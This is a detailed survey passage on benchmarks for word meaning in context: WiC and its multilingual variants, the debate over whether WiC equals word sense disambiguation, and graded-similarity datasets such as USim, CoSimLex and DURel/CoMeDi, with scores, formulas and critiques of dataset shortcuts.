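Running a model that ignores the sentences is a simple way to check whether a test needs context. In WiC, a static embedding gives the word the same vector in both sentences, so the cosine is 1 for every item. Any threshold then produces the same answer each time, which is correct for exactly 700 of the 1,400 test items. Inflected forms such as "justify" and "justifies" can cause small exceptions, since word2vec stores them separately. A score above 50% therefore has to come from something other than a fixed vector for the word, whereas on SCWS a fixed vector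 was enough to reach 0.65.

The baseline doesn't rule out every shortcut, though. When WiC was published in 2019, the best model was 24-layer BERT, which got 65.5% right. It answered "same" when the cosine between the two vectors passed a threshold chosen on the development data. The 12-layer version got 65.4%. A bag-of-words method, which averaged the word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence and compared the two averages, got 58.7%. This method doesn't single out the target word, but it works because sentences on similar topics tend to use a word in the same sense. BERT scored about 15 points above guessing but only about 7 above this crude measure of topic.

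ELMo did no better than the bag of words; its first layer scored 57.7%. Replacing the cosine threshold with a small neural network trained on the pairs of vectors lowered the score of 24-layer BERT to 57.4%, probably because there were too few training items.

Later scores rose, but not steadily. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, cite 72.1% as the state of the art, from a version of BERT trained with WordNet information. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports only 64.6% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of 24-layer BERT. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, though, because PaLM answered a written question and the BERT score came from comparing vectors.

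Hauer and Kondrak also beat the 72.1% without a language model. They identified both senses in about half the items by looking up the test sentences among WordNet's published examples, and guessed the rest. The expected accuracy was about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, and they got 76.1%. A model trained on WordNet's examples could have memorized some of the answers, so a high score on the original test is now hard to interpret.

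### Word-in-Context in other languages

*XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020) extended the task to twelve more languages, with over 80,000 items. Nine of the datasets come from versions of WordNet. The German, French and Italian ones come from Wiktionary, which lacks the links between senses that the team needed to remove fine distinctions.

For most of the languages tested, one native speaker labelled 100 items. Human accuracy ranged from 74% in German to 97% in Persian. The Persian set was the only one in which an annotator had paired the examples by hand, looking for distinctions that people would find clear. The low figures elsewhere may therefore be due more to unclear sense boundaries than to careless annotators. The largest multilingual model tested, trained only on the English items, scored between 64% in Japanese and 75% in Persian on the WordNet-based sets.

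In *SemEval-2021 Task 2*, Martelli, Kalach and colleagues (2021) tried to set the boundaries between meanings in advance. Their dataset, MCL-WiC, covers English, Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian, and includes adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns and verbs. Annotators chose sentences from Wikipedia and United Nations documents and consulted several dictionaries. They labelled a pair "same" only if the same definition applied to both uses of the word. In another part of the task, one sentence is in English and the other contains a translation of the word in another language.

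On 500 English pairs, agreement between two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.968. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. With equal numbers of "same" and "different" labels, pₑ is about 0.5, so a kappa of 0.968 means that the annotators agreed on roughly 98% of pairs. The best English system got 93.3% right. These results are far higher than those for WiC, where people worked without dictionaries, although the clearer sentences may also have helped.

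### Hiding the word or the sentence

A static baseline needs no training, but many systems train a classifier on labelled items. The classifier can pick up patterns that a cosine comparison would miss. Researchers can find these patterns by hiding part of the input and retraining the model.

In *AM2iCo*, Liu, Ponti and colleagues (2021) used several datasets to train multilingual BERT on whole items, on items with the target word masked, and on the target words alone. They also built a dataset, AM2iCo, which pairs English passages from Wikipedia with passages in 14 other languages.

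| Dataset | Whole item | Word hidden | Word alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC, English | 67.1 | 65.1 | 55.2 | 80.0 |
| XL-WiC, German | 81.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| MCL-WiC, English | 83.3 | 82.6 | 53.4 | 96.8 |
| AM2iCo, German, first version | 84.2 | 83.6 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| AM2iCo, German, final version | 80.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 | 93.5 |

All the figures are percentages. The human figure for MCL-WiC appears to be its kappa of 0.968, not a measured accuracy.

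In the German part of XL-WiC, BERT scored 80% when given only the target word, higher than humans scored when given the word and both sentences. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, attribute this to uneven labels within words. When a German word appears more than once in the training data, on average 87% of its items share one label, so a classifier can learn the word's usual label and ignore the sentences. The usual check for balance misses this problem because the two labels are equally common overall, so labels also need to be balanced for each word.

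In the English datasets, hiding the word makes little difference. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen measure this as the share of what a model learns from whole items that it can also learn without the target word:

context bias = (C − L) / (F − L)

F is the accuracy on whole items, C is the accuracy with the word hidden, and L is the accuracy of a model that is given no text and learns only how common each label is. For the WiC row above, taking L as 50 gives (65.1 − 50) / (67.1 − 50), or about 0.88. Replacing C with the accuracy with only the word shown gives the corresponding word bias, which is about 0.97 for German XL-WiC.

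Some reliance on context is unavoidable, because only the sentences differ between the two uses. But people also need to see the word. With the word hidden, annotators got 61% of WiC items right, compared with 65% for BERT. One item, labelled "different", contains the phrases "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip". An annotator who couldn't see "breed" guessed "type", which has the same meaning in both phrases, and reasonably answered "same".

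Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen examined 20 items where, with the word hidden, BERT matched the label but the annotators didn't. In 11 of them, the annotators had guessed another suitable word that changed the correct answer. When the researchers put those words into the sentences, BERT kept its original answer in 7 of the 11. The sample is small and was chosen from items where BERT and people disagreed, but it suggests that BERT often compared the sentences regardless of what the word meant in them. The researchers acknowledge that BERT may also be unusually good at working from the surrounding text, since it was originally trained to recover hidden words.

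AM2iCo includes items designed to prevent this. In one example, "Apollo" meant the space programme in both languages, and the team then made "NASA" the target word in one of them. The passages are still about the same topic, but the correct answer changes to "different". About a quarter of the dataset is made up of these items. In German, they widened the gap between scores on whole items and scores on items with the target word hidden from 0.6 to 6.4 points. BERT got 73.7% of them right, compared with 83.1% of the other items.

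They also created a new shortcut. Using the word alone gave 50% in the first version but gives 66.9% in the final one, because a mismatch like "Apollo" and "NASA" reveals the answer. If a quarter of a balanced dataset consists of obvious mismatches, a model could answer "different" to those and "same" to everything else, and get 75% right without using the passages. Because removing one shortcut can create another, researchers need to run both tests on the finished dataset.

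The tests apply to trained classifiers. A cosine threshold can't learn which label goes with which word, so the problem in German XL-WiC affects it less. On AM2iCo, multilingual BERT with a cosine threshold scored between 57% and 67%, depending on the language. These scores are lower than most of the trained results but easier to attribute to the vectors.

### Is it the same task as word sense disambiguation?

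Hauer and Kondrak argue that Word-in-Context is equivalent to word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's sense from a fixed list, because a method for solving either task can be used to solve the other. Their argument depends on the hypothesis that two uses of a word share a meaning exactly when they belong to the same dictionary sense.

Given this hypothesis, a disambiguation system can solve a Word-in-Context item by choosing a sense for each sentence and checking whether the two match. Conversely, a Word-in-Context system can disambiguate a word by comparing its sentence with an example of each possible sense and choosing the sense whose example it labels "same". A third task, target sense verification (the "TSV" in the paper's title), is to check whether a use matches one given sense.

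Hauer and Kondrak tested the hypothesis on MCL-WiC because WiC's labels come from dictionary senses and so could never contradict it. Their disambiguation system chose the right WordNet sense with probability p = 0.801 on standard data, and the words had k = 4.73 senses on average. If errors are equally likely to fall on any wrong sense, the system chooses each wrong sense with probability q = (1 − p)/(k − 1) = 0.053. When the system chooses the same sense for both uses of a word, whether or not that sense is correct, the method answers "same", which is right for "same" items and wrong for "different" items.

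- Probability of getting a "same" item right: p² + (k − 1)q² ≈ 0.65
- Probability of getting a "different" item wrong: 2pq + (k − 2)q² ≈ 0.09

The expected accuracy is therefore (0.65 + 0.91)/2, or 78%, and the system got 78.5% of 975 items right. Hauer and Kondrak assigned senses to 60 random items by hand, and 55 fitted the hypothesis. They attributed the other five to mistakes in the data or senses missing from WordNet.

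In the opposite direction, a Word-in-Context system chose the correct sense for 47.9% of 455 uses. Hauer and Kondrak had expected 34%, assuming that a single wrong comparison would make the result wrong. But their method took the sense with the highest score, so it could still choose correctly despite some wrong comparisons. In principle, the system should have labelled exactly one sense "same" for each use, but it did so for only 48.

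The evidence is weaker than it looks because the MCL-WiC annotators also used dictionaries, so their agreement with WordNet shows mainly that dictionaries divide meanings in similar ways. The treatment of exceptions also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. For example, MCL-WiC labels "campaign" as having the same meaning in a phrase about an election and one about changing behaviour. Hauer and Kondrak found two definitions in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and classified the label as an error, though an ordinary reader might well agree with the label.

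### "WiC is Not WSD"

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) accept in *WiC is Not WSD* that one task can be converted into the other, but deny that the two tasks test language models in the same way. A list of senses specifies how fine a model's distinctions should be. Without one, the model has to infer where the annotators separated one meaning from another.

They tested this with six open models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. One dataset has 2,798 sentence pairs for 20 nouns with 53 clearly distinct senses, such as the two meanings of "bank". The other has 1,185 pairs for 924 words and uses WordNet's finer distinctions, which separate the sense of "room" in "room for improvement" from that in "room to pass". The original WiC pruned close senses, but the description of this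 second dataset doesn't mention doing so. The models answered written questions, with or without a list of senses and with or without explaining their reasoning first.

| Task | Explanation first | Senses listed | Senses not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different, broad senses | Yes | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| Same or different, broad senses | No | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| Same or different, fine senses | Yes | 71.4 | 66.8 |
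| Same or different, fine senses | No | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| Choosing a broad sense for one sentence | Yes | 92.7 | – |
| Choosing a broad sense for one sentence | No | 86.3 | – |

These are average accuracies in percent. Listing the senses raised the average by 4 to 7 points in every comparison, but it did not help every model. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning, the list lowered its score on broad senses from 73.0% to 61.5%. The other five models gained an average of 10 points in the same comparison.

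As Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues point out, a list of senses gives a model both the right level of detail and definitions. The definitions may help the model identify a meaning it would have missed, so the improvement could come from either effect or both.

They also note that models scored 92.7% when choosing a sense for one sentence but only 84.9% when comparing two sentences with the same senses listed. They take this as a sign that comparison adds a difficulty of its own. But much of the gap comes from having two chances to make a mistake. With p = 0.927 and k = 53/20 = 2.65, Hauer and Kondrak's formulas give an expected accuracy of about 89% for the comparison.

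The models' actual results were very close to this when they chose a sense for each sentence separately and a program checked whether the two senses matched. All scores below are for broad senses, with an explanation first.

| Model | Direct, no senses listed | Direct, senses listed | Two separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.9 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.0 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
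| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 89.3 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 80.8 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 84.2 | 87.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.0 | 61.5 | 82.3 |
| Average | 78.5 | 84.9 | 89.1 |

Without Mistral 7B, the averages for the last two columns are 89.6% and 90.5%, so when the senses are listed, comparing two sentences is only slightly harder for these models than choosing two senses. That supports Hauer and Kondrak more than the title *WiC is Not WSD* suggests. The large difference comes from whether the models are given a list of senses, and Hauer and Kondrak's argument assumes that both tasks use the same senses.

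### Errors or different boundaries?

With broad senses, no list of those senses and no request for an explanation, the models answered "different" for 69.1% of the pairs, although only half were labelled that way. They correctly identified 94.0% of the "different" pairs but only 55.8% of the "same" pairs. Listing the senses and asking for an explanation reduced the share of "different" answers to 60.8% and raised accuracy on "same" pairs to 73.8%.

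A model that understands both sentences could still show such a bias if it separates meanings differently from the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, someone joins a tennis club in the first sentence, and a club votes to raise its fees in the second. The label is "same", but a model may treat a social group and a decision-making body as different meanings. Asking the model for an explanation may encourage this when the sense distinctions are fine, and doing so slightly lowered the average scores in those cases. A cosine threshold partly avoids the problem because the researcher uses labelled examples to fit it to the dataset's own boundary.

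Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues had people re-annotate a sample of the model's answers that didn't match the labels, to check how many were real errors. Annotators first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's explanation and assessed its answer.

| Annotators' verdict | Broad senses | Fine senses |
|---|---|---|
| Model was correct | 39 | 76 |
| Model misunderstood the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
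| Model understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other, missing or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

With fine senses, annotators sided with the model in 76 of 140 cases (54%) and found a misunderstanding of the word in 19. They marked 31 of the model's distinctions as too fine and 14 as too coarse. With broad senses, they marked 32 as too fine and none as too coarse. Real misunderstandings were more common with broad senses, probably because these left less room for reasonable disagreement.

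Only 40 of the 140 fine-grained cases had two annotators, and a fluent explanation may have persuaded some people that the model was right. The sample also contains only cases where the models appeared to be wrong. If more than half of the labels in those cases are doubtful, some of the labels that the models matched are probably doubtful too, so adding the 54% back to the models' scores would overstate their accuracy.

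The original WiC pruning study also supports this, since people without a dictionary matched only 57% of the labels for closely related senses. Using a dictionary or listing the senses makes the labels more consistent, but a model then has to reproduce that dictionary's boundaries. The tennis club and the voting club share some meaning but differ slightly. A model could place their vectors slightly apart, as a reader might, and still be marked wrong if the distance falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A graded rating would let people record the small difference without deciding whether it amounts to a separate meaning.

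## Graded similarity in context: USim, CoSimLex and later rating tasks

A yes-or-no label can record sense selection but not contextual modulation. Butter sizzling in a pan and butter hard from the fridge have the same dictionary sense, so a dataset like Word-in-Context would label the two uses "same", and a model could be marked correct even if it gave both the same vector. To capture such differences, researchers ask people to rate similarity on a scale. In USim, people rate how similar two uses of one word are. In CoSimLex, they rate two different words in one passage, and researchers check how the rating changes in another passage.

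### USim: two uses of one word

Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, asked whether people can rate differences in meaning consistently without a dictionary. In their USim ("usage similarity") task, annotators read two sentences that share a word and rate how similar the word's meaning is in the two, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). The annotators received no training and little guidance because the researchers wanted ordinary speakers' intuitions.

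Three annotators rated 34 words in the first round, and eight rated 26 words in the second. Nearly every word had ten sentences, which annotators compared with one another, making 45 pairs per word. The rounds contain 1,512 and 1,142 pairs, excluding the few that an annotator felt unable to judge. The average Spearman correlation between two annotators was 0.55 in the first round and 0.62 in the second.

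Annotators often used the middle of the scale. Ratings of 2, 3 or 4 made up 52% of the first round and 39% of the second, and every annotator gave some. In one pair, "neat" appears in a sentence about making messy reality neater than it is and in a description of a landscape. Its eight ratings run from 3 to 5 and average 4.0. With a yes-or-no label, annotators would have had to mark the metaphor as either a new meaning or no change.

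A rating scale may also lead people to see differences of degree. In a companion task, the annotators rated how well each WordNet sense of a word fitted a sentence. Those who started with this task gave the top rating to more than one sense in 36% of sentences, compared with 23% for those who had first picked a single best sense for each sentence. The task format evidently affects the answers, but even 23% is well above the rates in two older datasets, where annotators normally chose one sense and only 0.3% and 8% of sentences were given several.

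Erk and colleagues also tested an assumption behind every model that represents uses as points in space, namely that the distance between two uses cannot exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The psychologist Amos Tversky had argued that similarity judgments break this rule. In his example, Jamaica resembles Cuba, which is nearby, and Cuba resembled Russia politically, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Erk and colleagues turned each average similarity s into a distance, 6 − s, and found that 99.2% of sentence triples obeyed the rule in the first round and all did in the second.

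The conversion makes the rule easier to satisfy because it puts two identical uses at a distance of 1 instead of 0. Suppose three uses have similarities of 4, 4 and 2.5. Converting with 6 − s gives distances of 2, 2 and 3.5, which satisfy the rule, while 5 − s gives 1, 1 and 2.5, which violate it. The result therefore supports spatial models less strongly than the percentages suggest.

Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen (2019), in *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes*, compared several kinds of vectors with the USim ratings. GloVe gives the target word the same vector in both sentences, so they averaged its vectors for all the words in each sentence, which gave a Spearman correlation of 0.14. Averaging BERT's vectors over the whole sentence gave 0.29, and using BERT's vector for the target word alone gave 0.52. ELMo's vectors for the target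 word gave 0.18. BERT's advantage here comes mostly from the target word's own vector, which is what an evaluation of contextualized embeddings should measure.

BERT's correlation also differed greatly between words, from 0.81 for "fire" to −0.11 for "suffer". The average ratings for "suffer" all lie between 3.6 and 4.9, which leaves little variation to predict. BERT tended to do better on words whose annotators agreed more closely, and the correlation between its per-word results and annotator agreement was 0.59. A low score for one word may therefore be due as much to the word as to the model.

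### How CoSimLex works

USim compares only uses of the same word. CoSimLex uses pairs of different words from SimLex-999, so researchers can compare ratings of a pair in context with ratings of the same pair without context. *SemEval-2020 Task 3* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished dataset, which was used as the test in an international language-processing competition.

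Besides sense selection and modulation, the team wanted to capture a broader effect they call salience manipulation. Modulation affects a single word, as when "poured" makes readers picture butter as liquid. A passage about veganism can make readers think about which foods come from animals, which affects how they compare any foods afterwards. Butter and margarine seem alike to someone thinking about baking, because both are solid, but someone thinking about veganism may find margarine closer to olive oil. If context works this way, readers need to read a passage properly before they see which words to compare.

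For each pair of words, the team looked for Wikipedia passages of three consecutive sentences that contained each word exactly once. They used ELMo and BERT to find passages in which the two words looked especially similar or different, and added some at random. From eight candidates (16 in the languages with less text), an expert chose the two that seemed to give the greatest contrast.

CoSimLex collected ratings in two steps. People first read a passage and wrote down two words "inspired by it", without knowing which words they would have to compare. They then saw the passage again with the two target words in bold and rated how similar the words were from 0 to 6, which the team later converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Armendariz and colleagues suspected that the raters for SCWS had looked only at the words in bold. When they put the target words in bold from the start in a pilot study,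 raters agreed much less and their ratings differed much less between passages. In another pilot, some passages that didn't contain the target words still changed people's ratings, as the idea of salience predicts.

In English, 27 people rated each pair in one passage and another 27 rated it in the other. About 21 ratings per passage remained after the team removed unreliable raters. For Croatian, Slovene and Finnish, the team directly recruited 12 people, who rated each pair in both passages, a week apart. The dataset has 1,174 average ratings, two for each of its 587 pairs.

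| Language | Pairs | Agreement | Average change between passages | Pairs with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 340 | 0.77 | 2.16 | 61% |
| Croatian | 112 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 54% |
| Slovene | 111 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 46% |
| Finnish | 24 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 29% |

Agreement measures how closely each rater matches the average of the others. The English figure almost equals the 0.78 for SimLex-999, so adding passages did not make raters less consistent. The last column is based on a Mann-Whitney U test, with a threshold of p < 0.05, of whether ratings tend to be higher in one passage than in the other. About 207 of the 340 English pairs (61%) passed, compared with the 17 or so expected by chance if context had no effect. Because the team picked passages for contrast, the 61% is not an estimate of how often context matters in ordinary text.

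### Man and warrior

SimLex-999 gives "man" and "warrior" a similarity of 4.72. In CoSimLex, the pair's average rating is 7.88 in a passage that describes two fighters who died in battle, first as "these young men" and then as "these two warriors". The rating falls to 3.27 in the other passage, which is about a woman warrior in a clan of foxes who has to keep the balance "between man and fox".

A static embedding gives the pair the same cosine in both passages, so it predicts a change of 0. The actual change is 3.27 − 7.88 = −4.61. Even the best single score it could give, the midpoint of 5.58, would be off by 2.3 points in each passage.

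The example combines several effects of context. "Man" means male people in the first passage and humankind in the second, which is sense selection. The second passage also emphasizes the warrior's sex. In the first passage, the men and the warriors are the same two people, so some raters may have given a high score for shared reference, which isn't quite the same as similar meaning. This problem is less likely with a pair like "friendly" and "generous", which describe qualities. The ratings for that pair, 4.44 and 3.92, do not differ significantly.

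### Scoring change and scoring level

The competition had two subtasks. In the first, systems predicted how much a pair's similarity changed from one passage to the other. In the second, they predicted the ratings themselves. With contextualized embeddings, the predicted change for words a and b is

Δ = cos(a₂, b₂) − cos(a₁, b₁)

where a₁ is the vector for word a in the first passage and a₂ its vector in the second.

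The organizers scored change with the uncentred correlation. For human changes x and predicted changes y, its standard form is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

This is Pearson's coefficient without subtracting the means, and it equals the cosine between the list of human changes and the list of predicted ones. The competition paper prints the denominator with the squares outside the sums, as (Σx)² and (Σy)². The example below, which uses human ratings from CoSimLex and invented cosines, shows that this must be a misprint.

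| Pair | Human ratings in the two passages | Human change | Invented cosines | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man – warrior | 7.88, 3.27 | −4.61 | 0.70, 0.60 | −0.10 |
| water – ice | 2.57, 8.13 | +5.56 | 0.40, 0.48 | +0.08 |
| arm – neck | 3.81, 1.27 | −2.54 | 0.90, 0.91 | +0.01 |

The products of the changes add up to 0.880, and the squares of the changes add up to 58.6 for people and 0.0165 for the model. The uncentred correlation is therefore 0.880/√(58.6 × 0.0165), or about 0.90. The formula as printed would give about 55, but no correlation can exceed 1.

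Armendariz and colleagues chose the uncentred correlation because the sign of a change matters, since it shows in which passage a system scores the words as more similar. A more practical advantage is that the measure does not depend on the order of the passages, which is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the sign of both the human change and the predicted one, but their product and squares stay the same, so the uncentred correlation does too. The ordinary Pearson coefficient also depends on the means, which do change. In the example, swapping the passages for "arm" and "neck" raises it from 0.90 to 0.97, although the model is no better.

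For a static embedding, the formula becomes 0/0, so the embedding can't receive a score on this subtask. The overall size of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a model whose predicted changes are all ten times too small scores the same as it would if they were the right size.

The second subtask used the harmonic mean of the Pearson and Spearman correlations, 2PS/(P + S), calculated over all the individual ratings. The invented model does badly here because it gives "arm" and "neck" its two highest cosines, while people rated that pair low in both passages. Spearman's coefficient over the six ratings is −0.26, even though the same cosines scored 0.90 for change. Each prediction combines a general level for the pair with a shift for the passage, and measuring change removes the level by subtracting one passage's cosine from the other's.

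### Different winners for change and ratings

The same separation occurred in the competition.

| English system | Change | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ferryman | 0.774 | 0.437 |
| will_go | 0.768 | 0.695 |
| MultiSem | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| LMMS | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| MineriaUNAM | 0.544 | 0.723 |
| Multilingual BERT (baseline) | 0.713 | 0.573 |
| ELMo (for reference) | 0.570 | 0.510 |
| One rater against the rest | – | 0.77 |

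Ferryman, a version of BERT with added information about how distinctive each word is, came first of nine ranked teams on change and last of ten on ratings. MineriaUNAM came first on ratings and last on change, where even ELMo did better. It started from the human scores in SimLex-999 and adjusted them according to the words in the passage. Armendariz and colleagues conclude that much of its success came from those scores. The scores gave the system a good estimate of each pair's general similarity, which is enough to do well on ratings without following context closely.

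A single score for in-context similarity can therefore be misleading. If the competition had followed older benchmarks and used only the second subtask, the system that was worst at predicting the effect of context would have won. But a system can do well at both, since MultiSem and LMMS came within 0.02 of the best score on each subtask.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *MULTISEM at SemEval-2020 Task 3*, report that ordinary 12-layer BERT scored 0.715 on change and 0.661 on ratings. Among the models they submitted, the best on change had further training on Word-in-Context, which suggests that yes-or-no labels can also improve graded predictions. The best on ratings was trained to tell whether a substitute word fitted a sentence, fitted only other sentences, or was random.

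The two scores also diverge in their Finnish results, where one multilingual model scored 0.593 on change but only 0.192 on ratings. Garí Soler and Apidianaki attribute the low rating score to the model giving every pair a very high similarity. That can't be the whole explanation, because raising all the cosines equally leaves a correlation unchanged. The small differences between pairs must also have matched the human ratings poorly. With only 24 Finnish pairs, a few unusual ones can change the score a great deal.

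### CoSimLex with newer models

In *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to recognize whether two marked words in different sentences express the same concept. The words could be the same, as in Word-in-Context, or different. For comparison, they tested XL-LEXEME, a version of XLM-R trained only on pairs with the same word.

| Model | English change | English ratings | Croatian change | Croatian ratings |
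|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, layers 1–4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| XLM-R, layers 14–17 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| CALE, based on XLM-R | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Liétard and Loiseau report Pearson's coefficient for change and Spearman's for ratings, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2020. Still, English scores seem to have barely changed in five years. All these models are small by current standards (XLM-R has about 560 million parameters), so the table is little evidence of what the leading models of 2026 could do. The gain in Croatian is more interesting, because CALE's additional training used only English data.

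The training also changed whether word form or meaning had more effect on the distance between vectors. In plain XLM-R, two uses of the same word with different meanings were closer on average (a cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine, of 0.130) than two synonyms used with the same meaning (0.157). After training, the synonyms were closer, at 0.269 compared with 0.343 for the different meanings. A test that always compares a word with itself could not detect that form had the stronger effect in plain XLM-R, because the form is the same in every item.

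### Model-picked passages and the missing ceiling

The way the team found passages for CoSimLex is a weakness. According to the competition paper, the team used ELMo and BERT to select four of the eight candidates and chose the other four at random. According to the earlier CoSimLex paper, the team used the models to select all eight. Either way, the dataset probably contains too many passages between which BERT's similarity for the pair changes a lot, and too few where people notice a difference that BERT's similarity doesn't reflect, because selection with BERT would have missed those.

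The expert's choice may have added to the bias. If two passages were selected using BERT for their strong contrast and the expert also saw one, the pair was likely to enter the dataset. If the expert saw no contrast, other candidates replaced them. This favours items on which BERT's output already matched a human's judgement, and the competition's baseline and nearly all its entries were BERT or closely related models. The final ratings limit the effect because they came from other people, who did not always share the expert's view. In one Croatian pilot item, the ratings changed markedly in the direction opposite to the expert's prediction. A separate score for each system on pairs whose passages were both random candidates would show how large the bias is.

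The human performance figure of 0.77 in the results table applies only to ratings. The competition paper gives no human figure for change because, in English, different people rated the two passages. No English rater therefore has a change score to compare with the average. In the three smaller languages, the same people rated both passages, so a human figure for change should be possible.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the highest score a model could reach in English. The ratings of a pair in one passage have a standard deviation of about 2.24, and each average combines about 21 of them. The random error in an average therefore has a variance of 2.24²/21, or 0.24, and the error in the difference between two averages has twice that variance, 0.48. The average size of a change is 2.16, so the average squared change is at least 2.16², or 4.67. Error accounts for at most about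 a tenth of this. A model that predicted the true changes perfectly would score about √0.9, or 0.95.

This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, and using an average standard deviation slightly understates the error. But 0.95 is so far above Ferryman's 0.774 that rating noise can't explain most of the gap. Under the same assumptions, a single person who rated both passages would score only about 0.5 to 0.6, so outscoring one rater would be as weak evidence here as it is on SCWS.

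### The four-point DURel scale

A 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 has no clear linguistic meaning. DURel, a procedure for rating how related two uses of a word are, has only four levels. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) traces these levels to the linguist Andreas Blank's continuum of semantic proximity. Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues (2025), in *CoMeDi Shared Task*, illustrate the levels by comparing a use of "arm" for a girl's arm in a story with other uses of the word.

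| Rating | Meaning of the rating | Linguistic interpretation | "Arm" as part of a girl's body, compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identical | Identity | Another person's arm |
| 3 | Closely related | Context variance | The arm of the Statue of Liberty |
| 2 | Distantly related | Polysemy | An arm of the sea |
| 1 | Unrelated | Homonymy | Arms and ammunition |

Level 3 covers differences within a single sense, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. Raters only judge how related the two uses are. The terms in the third column are the researchers' interpretation, so a person who gives a 2 has not necessarily recognized polysemy. The boundary between 2 and 3 still depends on where one sense ends and another begins, but a rater who places it slightly differently is off by one point on a four-point scale, where a yes-or-no label would count the answer as simply wrong.

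Researchers developed DURel to study how words change over time. If uses of a word from different periods seem less related than uses from the same period, the word has probably changed meaning. In the original German dataset, five people rated the relatedness of 1,320 pairs of uses of 22 words, taken from texts of 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. *A Wind of Change* (2019) gives their average agreement as 0.66. Teams working on other languages adopted DURel's rating scale and eventually produced enough ratings to test language models.

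### CoMeDi: predicting the rating and the disagreement

The 2025 CoMeDi competition used about 490,000 of these judgments in seven languages. In its first task, systems had to predict the median rating of each pair of uses, as an exact whole number from 1 to 4. The organizers scored them with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between predictions and medians, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The version for ordered labels penalizes a prediction of 1 more than a prediction of 3 when the answer is 4.

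Most systems computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two uses and applied three thresholds to turn it into one of four labels. The best team averaged 0.66 over the seven languages. Plain XLM-R with thresholds scored 0.12 and XL-LEXEME scored 0.58, so previous training on Word-in-Context labels accounted for most of the improvement. The organizers put the human upper bound at 0.95, but this is too high because they had excluded every pair on which two annotators differed by more than one point or whose median was fractional. In Chinese, each pair had exactly two annotators, so only pairs with perfect agreement remained and the bound was necessarily 1.0.

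Yadav and Schlechtweg (2025), in *XL-DURel*, later reached 0.67 with a single model for all languages. They also tested whether graded labels help with yes-or-no questions. A model trained on the four-point ratings scored 0.63 on Word-in-Context data, against 0.57 for a model trained on the same ratings reduced to "same" and "different". Yadav and Schlechtweg take this as evidence that models learn more about meaning from finer ratings. But the two models also had different training objectives, which may account for part of the gain. Repeated runs of some models varied by 0.01 to 0.03, which is as large as XL-DURel's lead over the best CoMeDi team.

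In the second CoMeDi task, systems had to predict how much annotators disagreed, which an average or median rating hides. For example, one USim pair uses "dismiss" in a sentence about actions that people dismiss as irrelevant and in another that tells the reader to thank and dismiss an imaginary gremlin. Its eight ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average of about 3.1 suggests moderate similarity, but one annotator saw the same meaning and another saw nothing in common. Dismissing the gremlin could plausibly mean sending it away or just ignoring it, so neither annotator was necessarily careless.

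CoMeDi measured disagreement as the average difference between all pairs of annotators:

D = Σ|jₐ − j_b| / m

where jₐ and j_b are two annotators' ratings and m is the number of annotator pairs. For ratings of 2, 3 and 2, the differences are 1, 0 and 1, and D is 2/3. Systems had to rank items by D, and the organizers scored the rankings with Spearman's coefficient.

The results were poor. The winning team trained a model on individual ratings and used the spread of the model's predicted probabilities over the four labels as a sign of disagreement. The team averaged 0.23, and no team scored above 0.08 in English. The best score in any language was 0.54, in Chinese. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspect that this higher score is partly an artefact of the formula, because D depends on the number of ratings. Ratings of 1 and 4 give a D of 3, but a third rating of 1 lowers it to 2. Chinese items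 always had two annotators, but in most languages the number varied between items and was not given to the systems.

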